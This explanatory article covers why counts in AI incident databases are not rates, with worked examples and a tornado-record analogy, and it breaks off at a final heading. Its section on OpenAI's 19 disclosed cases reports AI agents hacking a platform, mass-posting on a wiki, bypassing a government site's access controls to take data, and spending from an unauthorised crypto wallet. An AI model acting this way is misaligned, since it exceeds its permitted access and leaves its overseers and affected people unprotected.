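# Correcting for reporting bias when estimating how often AI incidents happen and how severe they are

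## What do AI incident databases count, and why is a count not a rate?

An AI incident database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Entries include a robotaxi that struck two pedestrians, a cloned voice used in a $13,000 extortion call, and court filings with invented citations. Most of the material comes from the news. The yearly totals have risen steeply since 2022, and journalists often treat them as a measure of how dangerous AI is becoming.

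The total in an incident database can rise because AI systems cause harm more often per use, because more people use them, or because reporters and editors look harder for cases. Reporting bias is the distortion that results when some events are more likely than others to be recorded. Correcting for it means estimating the events that were not recorded. Meteorologists have worked on a similar problem with tornadoes for much longer.

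### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Its working definition dates from 2022, when *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Under the AIID's editorial guide, editors record publicly documented allegations and do not rule on every factual claim. The AIID puts risks that have not yet led to any known harm in a separate class, called issues.

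A report is one article, filing or submission that describes an incident, and a single incident can have many reports. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which formed one incident with 18 reports, and treats the number of reports as a proxy for public interest. On 13 October 2025 the AIID held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or between four and five reports per incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The two counts are easy to confuse. The 6,173 in the title of a talk by the AIID's founder, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), is a count of reports, and there were far fewer incidents.

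A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not. Aviation has separate terms for near misses and harmful events. A cockpit fire, for example, is an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out and an "accident" if it burns someone. The AIID uses "incident" for both. Near misses are much harder to collect for AI than for aircraft. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes them as failures caught before execution, and notes that aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting them while healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised ones. A database built on news will hold few near misses, because a failure that an engineer catches in time rarely becomes a news story.

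The amount of harm in one incident also varies widely. McGregor and colleagues saw early on that a single system can produce thousands of nearly identical failures, more than editors could index individually, and proposed filing the repeats as "variants" of the first case. The AIID has one incident for Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly in July 2026. It has two incidents for scammers who sent AI-generated pictures of lost dogs to two Florida families.

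Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 individual cases, almost all of them from two entries that summarised harm across many users.

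### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began with a search by a research assistant, Sam Yoon. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, Yoon took keywords from existing lists of links, ran Google searches and read the relevant results on the first three pages. Today anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it belongs, using criteria that the AIID calls adaptive and that expand as new kinds of case come in. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, uses the AIID as its main source because the database's records are reliable and stable. The report also notes that manual review slows additions and that coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible events.

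The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), or AIM. Its automated pipeline processes news in several languages, groups articles about the same event and labels each group with AI-written summaries and reasons. This catches far more events, but it also lets in items that a human editor might leave out. AIM also logs "hazards", which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm. In September 2026 these included a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts and a dispute over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. Duplicates are common too. For the same self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching AIM entries for 2025, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

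The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository grew out of a list that Charlie Pownall, who works in reputation management, had started by 2020. Longterm Wiki's *AIAAIC Repository* describes it as an independent public database of incidents and controversies. Its scope is wider than the AIID's because it also covers controversies, which need not involve a specific harmful event, and algorithms, which need not be AI.

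The MIT AI Incident Tracker does not collect incidents itself. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, as the page stood on 18 November 2026, a language model had sorted 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause, severity and other features. This makes the AIID's incidents much easier to search and compare, but it does not make the database more complete. Because the tracker uses AIID incidents, a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

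All of these collections depend heavily on journalism. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC, yet still describes its sources as predominantly English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. The study also points out that harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone could report, so more searching would not close this gap.

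### The yearly totals, and why they keep moving

Stanford HAI's report, published in April 2026, gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. The yearly figure was under 100 before 2022. For AIM, the same report gives a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. On 18 September 2026 the AIM site listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. The AIID has no complete total for 2026 yet, but on 21 September the newest entry on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697.

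The number of incidents recorded for 2025 depends on when it was counted. In January 2026 the trade magazine Voice&Data reported 346 for the year, and three months later Stanford HAI reported 362. Both can be right, because editors file an incident under the date it happened and often learn of it long afterwards. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. More than forty of them are dated 2025 or earlier, including over thirty from 2025 itself, so a 2025 total taken that August would have been higher still.

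Editors' choices also affect the totals. While checking reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton, an AIID editor, searched the local press for older cases that media abroad had ignored. This added a cluster of Kosovo incidents to the database, some from August to December 2025. The count for those months rose because an editor searched old news coverage, not because more incidents had happened. The AIID gained 148 entries that quarter, up from 109 in the one before, according to Atherton's roundup of May 2026, but some of the 148 came from working through a backlog.

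People still regularly read the totals as a measure of danger. Wanyoike (2025), in *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024*, an infographic in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, wrote that the rise to 233 incidents in 2024 "points to growing challenges around the safe and ethical deployment of AI technologies". Voice&Data took the 2025 figure to suggest that safeguards "have struggled to keep pace" with misuse. A more dramatic case came in September 2026, when *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed a news story about security incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies. Days earlier, the public figure had been in the dozens. The jump came from the disclosure of incidents that had already happened, most without known harm in the real world.

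The people who run the databases usually caution against reading their counts as rates. According to the AIID's first methodology page, readers should treat the collection as representative of "public incidents" only. Atherton writes that clusters in the data "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred" in a given country, company or period. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article that opens with the rising numbers, also reports Atherton's view that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. A newer tracker of AI-assisted cyberattacks, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, with the warning that its counts show "what got noticed and written up". However, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) calls the AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms in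 the real world", which invites the reading that the AIID's editors caution against.

### Three factors behind every count

A simple identity separates the possible causes of a rising count:

expected count = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of true incidents per unit of exposure. The reporting rate is the share of true incidents that end up in a given database, so it differs between the AIID and AIM even for the same events. The count is "expected" because the actual number varies a little from year to year by chance.

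Growth factors multiply in the same way. If C, E, h and r stand for count, exposure, harm rate and reporting rate, and the subscripts 1 and 2 for two successive years, then

C₂/C₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (r₂/r₁)

Suppose a database recorded 100 incidents last year and 200 this year, while exposure, measured in hours of use, tripled and the reporting rate rose by 50%. The harm rate would have changed by a factor of 2 ÷ (3 × 1.5), or about 0.44. The count doubled even though each hour of use became less than half as likely to end in harm.

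The same doubling is compatible with the opposite conclusion. Let exposure grow by only a quarter, and let the reporting rate fall by a fifth because editors are short of time and the press has grown bored with the subject. Now the harm rate has changed by 2 ÷ (1.25 × 0.8), which is exactly 2. With invented starting values, the two cases look like this:

| | Last year | This year, if use tripled and reporting improved | This year, if use grew slightly and reporting declined |
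|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (million hours of use) | 10 | 30 | 12.5 |
| Harm rate (true incidents per million hours) | 100 | 44.4 | 200 |
| True incidents | 1,000 | 1,333 | 2,500 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Incidents in the database | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Someone who sees only the bottom row cannot tell which of the two years has happened. In the third row, the number of people harmed goes up by a third even where the harm rate drops by more than half, because AI is used for so many more hours. A falling harm rate therefore shows that AI is becoming safer per use, but not that it is doing less damage overall.

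Knowing the exposure helps, but it doesn't remove reporting bias. A count divided by exposure gives the harm rate multiplied by the reporting rate, so a change in reporting can still be mistaken for a change in the harm rate. If the reporting rate could have changed by anything from halving to doubling between two years, the growth in the harm rate is uncertain by a factor of four, even with perfect data on use.

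The factors also tend to move together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, points out that growing use of AI attracts attention, which brings in more reports. This is part of why recorded incidents rise with use. The paper also expects an opposite effect, because individual failures may stop being news once AI becomes routine. Nobody can tell from the count alone which effect is stronger.

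If the reporting rate stays constant, it cancels out of the growth equation however low it is, so researchers can track changes in the harm rate without knowing how many incidents are missing. Whether it stays constant depends on how incidents come to light and why some never reach a database.

Despite the 55 per cent rise from 2024 to 2025, the harm rate fell if the reporting rate held steady and exposure grew by more than 55 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure for one narrow kind of harm. They put the number of US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and the number with a harmful response at 2.4 million and 4 million. Harmful responses grew about 1.7-fold and conversations 3-fold, so harm per conversation fell to roughly 0.55 of its earlier level. These estimates are rough because they rest mainly on data that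 OpenAI published about its own users, extrapolated to other companies' chatbots. Still, they show a case in which harmful events probably increased while the product became safer.

No such figure exists for the AIID as a whole, and it is hard to see what unit it would use. Exposure could be measured in miles for robotaxis, conversations for chatbots, and perhaps the number of people who saw it for a deepfake scam. The yearly total adds up all these categories, each with its own exposure, harm rate and reporting rate, so it can rise because the mix has shifted. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds a large shift of this kind, with systems for generating video, voice or images now accounting for around half of reported incidents after a dramatic increase since 2022. The identity is therefore most useful for one kind of harm at a time.

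Rates with other denominators measure different things. The OECD notes on the AIM site that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. This corrects for the volume of coverage, but the proportion would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices. Stanford HAI cites a business survey in which 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024 and again in 2025, although among those affected, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. A survey can capture incidents that never made the news, but only if companies notice them and are willing to admit them.

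### Hazard, exposure and harm

The identity counts incidents and leaves out how bad they are. For that it helps to keep the damaging process apart from the damage. The hazard is the process itself, the exposure is whatever gives it a chance to do harm, and the harm is the result. A tornado that crosses empty farmland and then a town may have the same winds throughout. The hazard is constant, the exposure jumps at the edge of town, and nearly all the harm happens there. (The OECD's "hazards", events that might lead to harm, are something else.)

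The same analysis applies to an AI case from Atherton's list. In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a waterway. The hazard was the failure to stop for floodwater. The exposure was the fleet's driving, especially in heavy rain. The harm would depend on how deep the water was and whether anyone was inside. An empty car that drove into shallow water could have the same software fault and never make the news.

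Tornado records are a useful comparison because they have both of these weaknesses. A tornado usually enters the record only if someone is near it or finds its damage afterwards. Instruments rarely measure its winds directly, so surveyors infer its strength from the damage, and a violent tornado over open fields can be rated as weak. Meteorologists have developed methods for both problems. No published study appears to have applied them to AI incidents, and the analogy could fail in several places. More people in a county means more witnesses but has no effect on the number of tornadoes, whereas more use of an AI system produces both more failures and more people to notice them. People can also conceal AI incidents, unlike tornadoes. Companies have a motive to keep quiet because, as McGregor points out, a written record of harms may become evidence in a lawsuit, and attackers who use AI try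 to avoid detection.

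## Why do some AI incidents get recorded and others not?

An AI incident reaches a public database only if people notice the harm, connect it to an AI system, keep the evidence and pass it on. A journalist, a submitter and an editor must then each decide that the case is worth their time. The reporting rate in the count identity is the share of incidents that pass all these steps, so it can change whenever any of these people change their habits.

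Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass through to be recorded in a database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). A record of it must exist and survive, and must reach someone who reports it (disclosure). The database must then pick up that report (capture), and the case must fit the database's definition (scope). News coverage is not a separate filter in the funnel, but in practice it sits between disclosure and capture, because most of what the AIID and AIM pick up is journalism.

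### How small losses multiply

Each filter acts only on the incidents that got through the one before, so the losses multiply. With invented percentages, 1,000 true incidents might shrink like this:

| Filter | Share that gets through | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 800 |
| Attribution | 70% | 560 |
| Recording | 80% | 448 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 60% | 269 |
| Capture | 50% | 134 |
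| Scope | 90% | 121 |

No filter removes more than half of what reaches it, yet the database ends up with only 12% of the incidents.

Improvements multiply in the same way. If each of the six shares rose by a tenth, so that 80% became 88% and 70% became 77%, the database would hold 214 incidents instead of 121, a rise of 77% with no more incidents happening. A rise of less than 8% in each share would be enough to produce the AIID's whole 55% increase from 2024 to 2025. Reporting may not have improved by that much, but a change of that size would be hard to notice at any one stage.

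Reporting rates also vary widely around the 12% average, depending on the kind of incident. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a fatal collision involving an autonomous vehicle, which a regulator investigates, with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Suppose the reporting rate is 90% for the crashes and 0.1% for the credit decisions. Ten crashes would then produce nine entries and 10,000 unfair credit scores would produce ten, so the two problems would look about equally common.

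### Noticing the harm and tracing it to AI

An unfair credit score is harder to notice than a fatal crash, because each applicant sees only their own refusal. Someone would have to compare many applicants from different postcodes to see the unfairness, and usually only the lender has the data to do that.

Detection tends to improve over time as companies and outside researchers build tools to look for failures, and this pushes counts up. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives an example from OpenAI's transparency figures. Moderation notices, the company's own enforcement actions and child-safety reports together grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. The paper suggests that better detection may be hiding a fall in harm per message, but the numbers would look much the same if neither detection nor harm per message had changed. A policy decision can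 also dominate such counts. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared chats discoverable, and the bulk removal of old links made up over 80 per cent of the company's own enforcement actions that year. The paper left those removals out.

Deliberate misuse is an exception to the general improvement, not least because failed attacks go unreported, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.

Once someone has noticed a harm, they still have to connect it to AI. This is easy with a robotaxi, which has no human driver, but a rejected borrower may not know that a model scored the application. Even an expert can struggle, because attributing a harm to AI means claiming that it would not have happened without the AI. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) warns that the evidence needed to settle this is sometimes unattainable.

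An incident can enter the AIID without anyone knowing whose AI was involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the AIID in March 2025. In 9.4 per cent of them, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and 80 per cent of those cases involved deepfakes. A fake video of a celebrity makes the use of AI obvious even when nobody knows who made the video.

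Over time, people could become more or less likely to attribute incidents to AI. As they get used to the idea that AI causes trouble, they suspect it sooner, and because the AIID accepts allegations, a published suspicion may be enough for an entry. But a victim who cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one will report an ordinary fraud. As the fakes improve, more of these cases should be missing from AI databases, even if every one is reported to the police.

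For an incident to be recorded, the evidence also has to survive. A fatal crash leaves a police file, a damaged car and usually the vehicle's own data. In the credit-scoring example, the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. Paeth and colleagues note that device logs may not capture enough to reconstruct a failure, and may be destroyed or corrupted. Keeping logs longer therefore raises the reporting rate and lets investigators find incidents months after they happened.

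### Who discloses, and what counts as news

A regulator can make a fatal crash public without the company's consent. In the credit-scoring case, no single victim can afford to pursue a claim, and the lender has no reason to disclose the harm. Between these extremes, Mengesha and colleagues place both bias cases that litigation makes public and terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security.

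Companies have rarely volunteered information to the AIID. Since 2023 its editors have tagged official responses from the developers and deployers involved in an incident. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports with this tag, about 48 incidents, but only five were official, proactive statements from a responsible company. None appeared to have come to the database directly from a developer or deployer. An obvious reason, which Agarwal and Nene (2025) point to in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, is that reporting to the AIID and AIAAIC is voluntary and brings no reward. Companies have since begun to publish more on their own websites, which raises the number of known incidents, but they could stop doing so.

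Journalists then choose among the cases they hear about, preferring surprising or controversial ones, and their interests change over time. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project published on the AIID's blog, grouped the database's reports by text similarity and compared the groups over time. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. After that, reports about self-driving cars kept increasing, while reports about robots declined. By 2019 attention had moved towards systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and reports about ChatGPT surged in 2023.

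Chen and colleagues interpret the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalists' focus. That is plausible, but all of their articles came through the AIID, so the charts would look the same if submitters had lost interest in robots while newspapers kept writing about them. Robots may also have had fewer accidents.

As AI use grows, public attention increases news coverage of AI incidents, but incidents also become routine, which reduces coverage. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the second effect probably outweighs the first in the AIID, though this is a judgement and the paper measures neither effect. The judgement may well be right for chatbot errors but wrong for AI agents that break into computer systems, since such break-ins were still front-page news in the autumn of 2026.

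Language and geography also limit which incidents get recorded. Richards and colleagues describe the AIID's reports as almost exclusively English. In the data that Agarwal and Nene collected in May 2024, The Guardian was the largest source, with 143 reports, and the other leading sources were also British or American. AIAAIC listed 46.9 per cent of its incidents under the United States and 2.3 per cent under India. Translation software should reduce this bias. Some AIID contributors already use it to find foreign cases, so the number of recorded incidents outside the English-speaking world could grow quickly even if no more of them occur.

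A large enough scandal can be recorded even if it happens outside the English-speaking world. The AIID has an entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Like the credit-scoring example, this case involved a government system that treated certain groups unfairly in a country where few newspapers publish in English. But it also brought down the Dutch government, which newspapers around the world reported.

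Media attention distorts AIM's count in a different way, because its software groups articles about an event only within a four-day rolling window. Mengesha and colleagues note that a follow-up article a week or a month later may become a separate entry. A crash that leads to a trial, an appeal and an anniversary feature could add several incidents to AIM's total. In the AIID, the same coverage should add reports but not incidents, because editors attach new articles to the existing incident.

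### A small number of submitters

Most incidents that appear in the news never reach the AIID, because somebody has to submit them. Anyone can, but few people do so regularly. By the time of Mengesha and colleagues' 2026 paper, the database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. According to their correspondence with the AIID, most of these contributors submit an article because they happened to read it. Others set up keyword alerts or search actively.

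Even among the named contributors, the work is very unevenly divided. When Agarwal and Nene counted the AIID's 657 incidents in May 2024, the top seven entries in the list of submitters accounted for more than 70 per cent. One of the seven was "Anonymous", and another was the AIAAIC. Daniel Atherton, the editor who writes the AIID's roundups, had submitted 149 incidents, or 23 per cent. Richards and colleagues found the same pattern a year later. Most people had submitted a single report, a handful had submitted hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors.

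Because so few people are involved, individual habits can affect the statistics. The AIID had seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that this cluster may partly reflect sampling bias, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. If someone who supplies a fifth of all incidents took a year off, that year's total could fall by up to a fifth, depending on how many of those incidents others submitted.

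The number of reports per incident, McGregor's proxy for public interest, has the same weakness. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One of these submitters said they stopped searching for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. So an incident may have thirty reports because it greatly interested the public, or because one diligent submitter had time to keep searching.

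It isn't clear whether volunteers are catching a larger or smaller share of the AI incidents in the news. The number of named submitters rose from the 96 that Paeth and colleagues counted in 2024 to 123 in 2026, and better search tools let each of them cover more news. But the amount of AI news has also grown, and if it grows faster than the volunteers' capacity, the share they catch will fall.

Past data-collection effort is also hard to reconstruct. In a blog post, Chen and colleagues, who were students, wrote that the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022 and blamed "a limitation in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents". They gave no figures and did not explain the limitation. Yet in December 2022 McGregor and colleagues, who edit the database, announced that they had more than doubled the number of indexed incidents that year, to slightly over 400. The two statements could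 both be true, because the students analysed reports and the editors counted incidents. An editor who works through old cases in 2022 adds incidents without adding any news articles from 2022. But the dip is too poorly documented to base a correction on.

### Changing rules about what counts

Editors make the final decision about what to record, and their rules have changed along with the technology. By late 2022 the AIID's review queue held a backlog of submissions that did not qualify as incidents. One was an article about a Chinese "AI prosecutor" that had not yet harmed anyone. Another described research in which small changes to street signs fooled an image-recognition system. McGregor and colleagues moved such cases into a new class called "issues", which kept them out of the incident count.

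They introduced "variants" in the same post because they expected the curve of incidents "to soon become vertical" as companies released generative AI. If editors file every repeat as a variant, a fault adds one incident whether it harms one person or a million people in the same way. The count would then grow with the number of different failures and be a poor measure of how often each one happens.

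Some harms don't divide neatly into incidents under any rule. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch benefits scandal. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and an editor could reasonably record it as one incident or as one per family. Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem. The editors sometimes had enough reporting to give a single fake video its own entry, and sometimes filed a whole campaign as one incident because journalists had merged the details into a broader story. If newspapers switched from covering individual cases to covering trends, the number of recorded incidents could fall while the campaigns grew.

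Rule changes over time therefore have mixed effects on the count, since broader criteria raise it by letting in new kinds of harm, while grouping holds it down. Paeth and colleagues also planned to align the AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". That would make the databases easier to compare, but it could create a break in the AIID's series if cases moved from one category to the other.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

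Sometimes a series of incident records depends on one organisation's decision to look harder or disclose more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had also written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the wiki episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

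OpenAI published its rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. A month later, the published total was 19 cases.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the 19 cases date from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. The rise in reported cases therefore doesn't show that misbehaviour tripled in a month. In one case, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in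 September.

Sorting the cases by the date they happened removes the false jump in September and October, but the cases now cluster in May and June. This has at least three possible explanations: the agents may have behaved worse in those months, OpenAI may have searched the logs from that period most thoroughly, or it may not yet have found many of the later cases. In response to the incidents, the company also made two changes at once. It cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should reduce the number of such incidents, and it extended its monitoring to all of that traffic, which should increase the share it finds. Nobody outside OpenAI can use a list of 19 cases to separate these effects, especially since the company decides what goes on the list.

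### The jump in AI-related reports to NCMEC

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) recorded a much larger jump. Its CyberTipline receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The count rose 22-fold between 2024 and 2025, and a reader could easily conclude that criminals had begun to produce AI-generated abuse images on an enormous scale.

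Most of the increase came from Amazon AI Services, which submitted more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Amazon's reports concerned suspected abuse material detected in data for training AI models, and they contained no information about offenders or victims that the police could act on. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon found the material by automatically comparing its training data with a database of known abuse images of real victims. Amazon said that none of its roughly 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 involved AI-generated material. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying that it set up this reporting channel in 2024 and warned NCMEC then that the reports would not be actionable.

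Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain for 2025, roughly six times the 2024 total. This comparison is still loose because some of the 2024 reports may also have come through Amazon's new channel, and the remaining 400,000 include more than 12,000 reports in which other companies had found abuse material in training data. NCMEC's narrower figure is more useful. Excluding Amazon's submissions, more than 182,000 reports, about an eighth of the headline number, involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

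US law requires companies to report such material once they become aware of it, so the number of reports depends on how hard they look. It also depends on what the law requires them to report. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 per cent in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to a 2024 act that required companies to report trafficking for the first time. NCMEC considers the new figures a more realistic picture of abuse that had long been going on.

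Readers can correct the AI figure only because NCMEC published a breakdown by reporting company. Analysts can do a similar check on part of the AIID's data, which include the date of each submission and the submitter's name, unless the submitter chose to stay anonymous. They can see whether a rise came from one busy contributor or from many. The data do not show how many hours anyone spent searching, or which articles they read and decided not to submit.

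## How do meteorologists estimate the tornadoes that nobody reported?

Nobody recorded how hard people looked for tornadoes in 1980, just as the AIID's contributors don't record how long they search for incidents. But census takers recorded where people lived, and people are far more likely to notice a tornado near a town than one over empty ranchland. By comparing populated and empty areas, meteorologists have estimated that the official record is missing more than half of the tornadoes that occurred in the central United States between 1975 and 2018.

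### How the US tornado record is made

The main US record of tornadoes is the database of the Storm Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service. It goes back to 1950 and lists each tornado's time, location, damage rating, track and casualties (Elsner, Jagger and Fricker, 2016, *Statistical Models for Tornado Climatology*). Staff in the Weather Service's local offices do most of the work behind each entry. They hear of a possible tornado from residents, police, volunteer storm spotters or storm chasers, and may drive out to inspect the damage and decide whether a tornado caused it. The database is meant to have one entry per tornado, so a reported tornado corresponds to an incident in the AIID, not to a news article about one.

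The yearly number of reported tornadoes rose for decades until about 2005. Potvin, Broyles and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency by Accounting for Unreported and Underrated Tornadoes*, list several causes unrelated to the weather. The population grew and towns spread, which left fewer places where a tornado could pass unseen. In the early 1990s the Weather Service installed a network of Doppler radars, which measure motion inside a storm and help staff decide where to look for damage. Local offices also carried out more damage surveys, and more people took up storm spotting and chasing. With mobile internet and satellite navigation, a chaser can now report a tornado's position within seconds.

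A tornado goes through fewer steps than an AI incident before it is counted. *If a Tornado Occurs in a Field and No One Sees it* (2014), a conference talk, multiplies three probabilities: that someone sees the tornado, that they report it, and that an archive keeps the report. The last two steps can fail even in a crowded place. Meteorologists in communist Romania did not acknowledge that their country had tornadoes and blamed the damage on windstorms. A correction based on population density mainly accounts for tornadoes that nobody saw, so it would have been of little use in Romania. It suits the United States better, where tornadoes are usually missing from the record because nobody was nearby.

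### A model of the reported count

Potvin, Broyles and colleagues published the most developed correction in 2019, in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias*. The 2022 paper refines it. Both papers divide a square of the central United States, 1,800 km on a side, into 10 km cells, leaving out the corner that contains much of the Great Lakes. The remaining 28,800 cells averaged only about one reported tornado each in the 44 years from 1975 to 2018.

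For each cell, the expected number of reported tornadoes is the product of two unknowns:

μᵢ = λᵢ × rᵢ

For cell i, λᵢ (lambda) is the expected number of tornadoes that occur during the period, rᵢ is the reporting rate, and μᵢ (mu) is the expected number of reported tornadoes. In the identity for AI incidents, exposure times harm rate replaces λ.

The actual number of reported tornadoes, Nᵢ, scatters around μᵢ by chance:

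Nᵢ ~ NegBin(μᵢ, α), with variance μᵢ + μᵢ²/α

NegBin stands for the negative binomial distribution. One thunderstorm can produce several tornadoes, and some days bring dozens, so the counts vary more than the simpler Poisson distribution allows. The Poisson distribution assumes that tornadoes strike independently, and its variance equals its mean. The number α (alpha) controls the extra variation, and a small α means strong clustering.

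The reporting rate depends on population density:

xᵢ = T − log₁₀(Dᵢ) if the cell lies below the threshold density, and xᵢ = 0 otherwise

rᵢ = m + (1 − m) × e^(−b·xᵢ)

Dᵢ is the number of people per square kilometre, and T is the base-10 logarithm of the threshold density, above which the model treats reporting as complete. So xᵢ measures how far a cell's density is below the threshold, in factors of ten. The decay constant b sets how quickly reporting worsens as population density falls, and m is the lowest reporting rate the model allows. Potvin and colleagues added this minimum because early versions of the model gave reporting rates near zero in the sparsely populated west, which they thought unrealistic.

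For all tornadoes together, the 2022 paper estimates T at 2.00, which means 100 people per square kilometre, and m at 0.26. Take a cell with 10 people per square kilometre. Its logarithm is 1, so x = 2 − 1 = 1. With a decay constant of 1, chosen here only for illustration, the reporting rate is 0.26 + 0.74 × e^(−1), or about 0.53. Other densities give:

| People per square km | x | Reporting rate (with b = 1) | True tornadoes per reported tornado |
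|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 3.4 |

Suppose the true expected number of tornadoes in the cell with 10 people per square kilometre is 2.4. The expected number of reports is then 2.4 × 0.53, or about 1.28. The probability of no reports is 28% under a Poisson distribution and 44% under a negative binomial with α = 1 (again only an illustration). The count from a single cell therefore gives almost no information about how often tornadoes occur there, so the model has to be fitted to thousands of cells at once.

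It does so by letting the true frequency vary only gradually across the map:

λᵢ = e^(β₀ + ωᵢ)

Here β₀ sets the overall level and ωᵢ is a regional departure from it that is similar in neighbouring areas. The 2022 version allows only regional patterns that do not follow population density, which prevents the model from attributing a cluster of reports around a city to the weather. It also assumes that tornadoes do not form more often in populous areas. If they did, the model would attribute the difference to better reporting.

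The Bayesian fit starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the counts to work out which combinations of values remain likely. It produces averages with 90% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 90% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

In 2019, Potvin and colleagues compared population density with nine other variables that might explain the reporting rate, such as road density, tree cover, rough terrain and distance from the nearest city. They fitted a model using each variable to part of the map and used it to predict the tornado counts in the rest. With the exponential curve, population density explained 11.6% of the variation between cells, and the best alternative explained 7.1%. Both figures are low because a 10 km cell has so few tornadoes. Models that combined several variables did hardly any better.

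### Why counts alone cannot separate frequency from reporting

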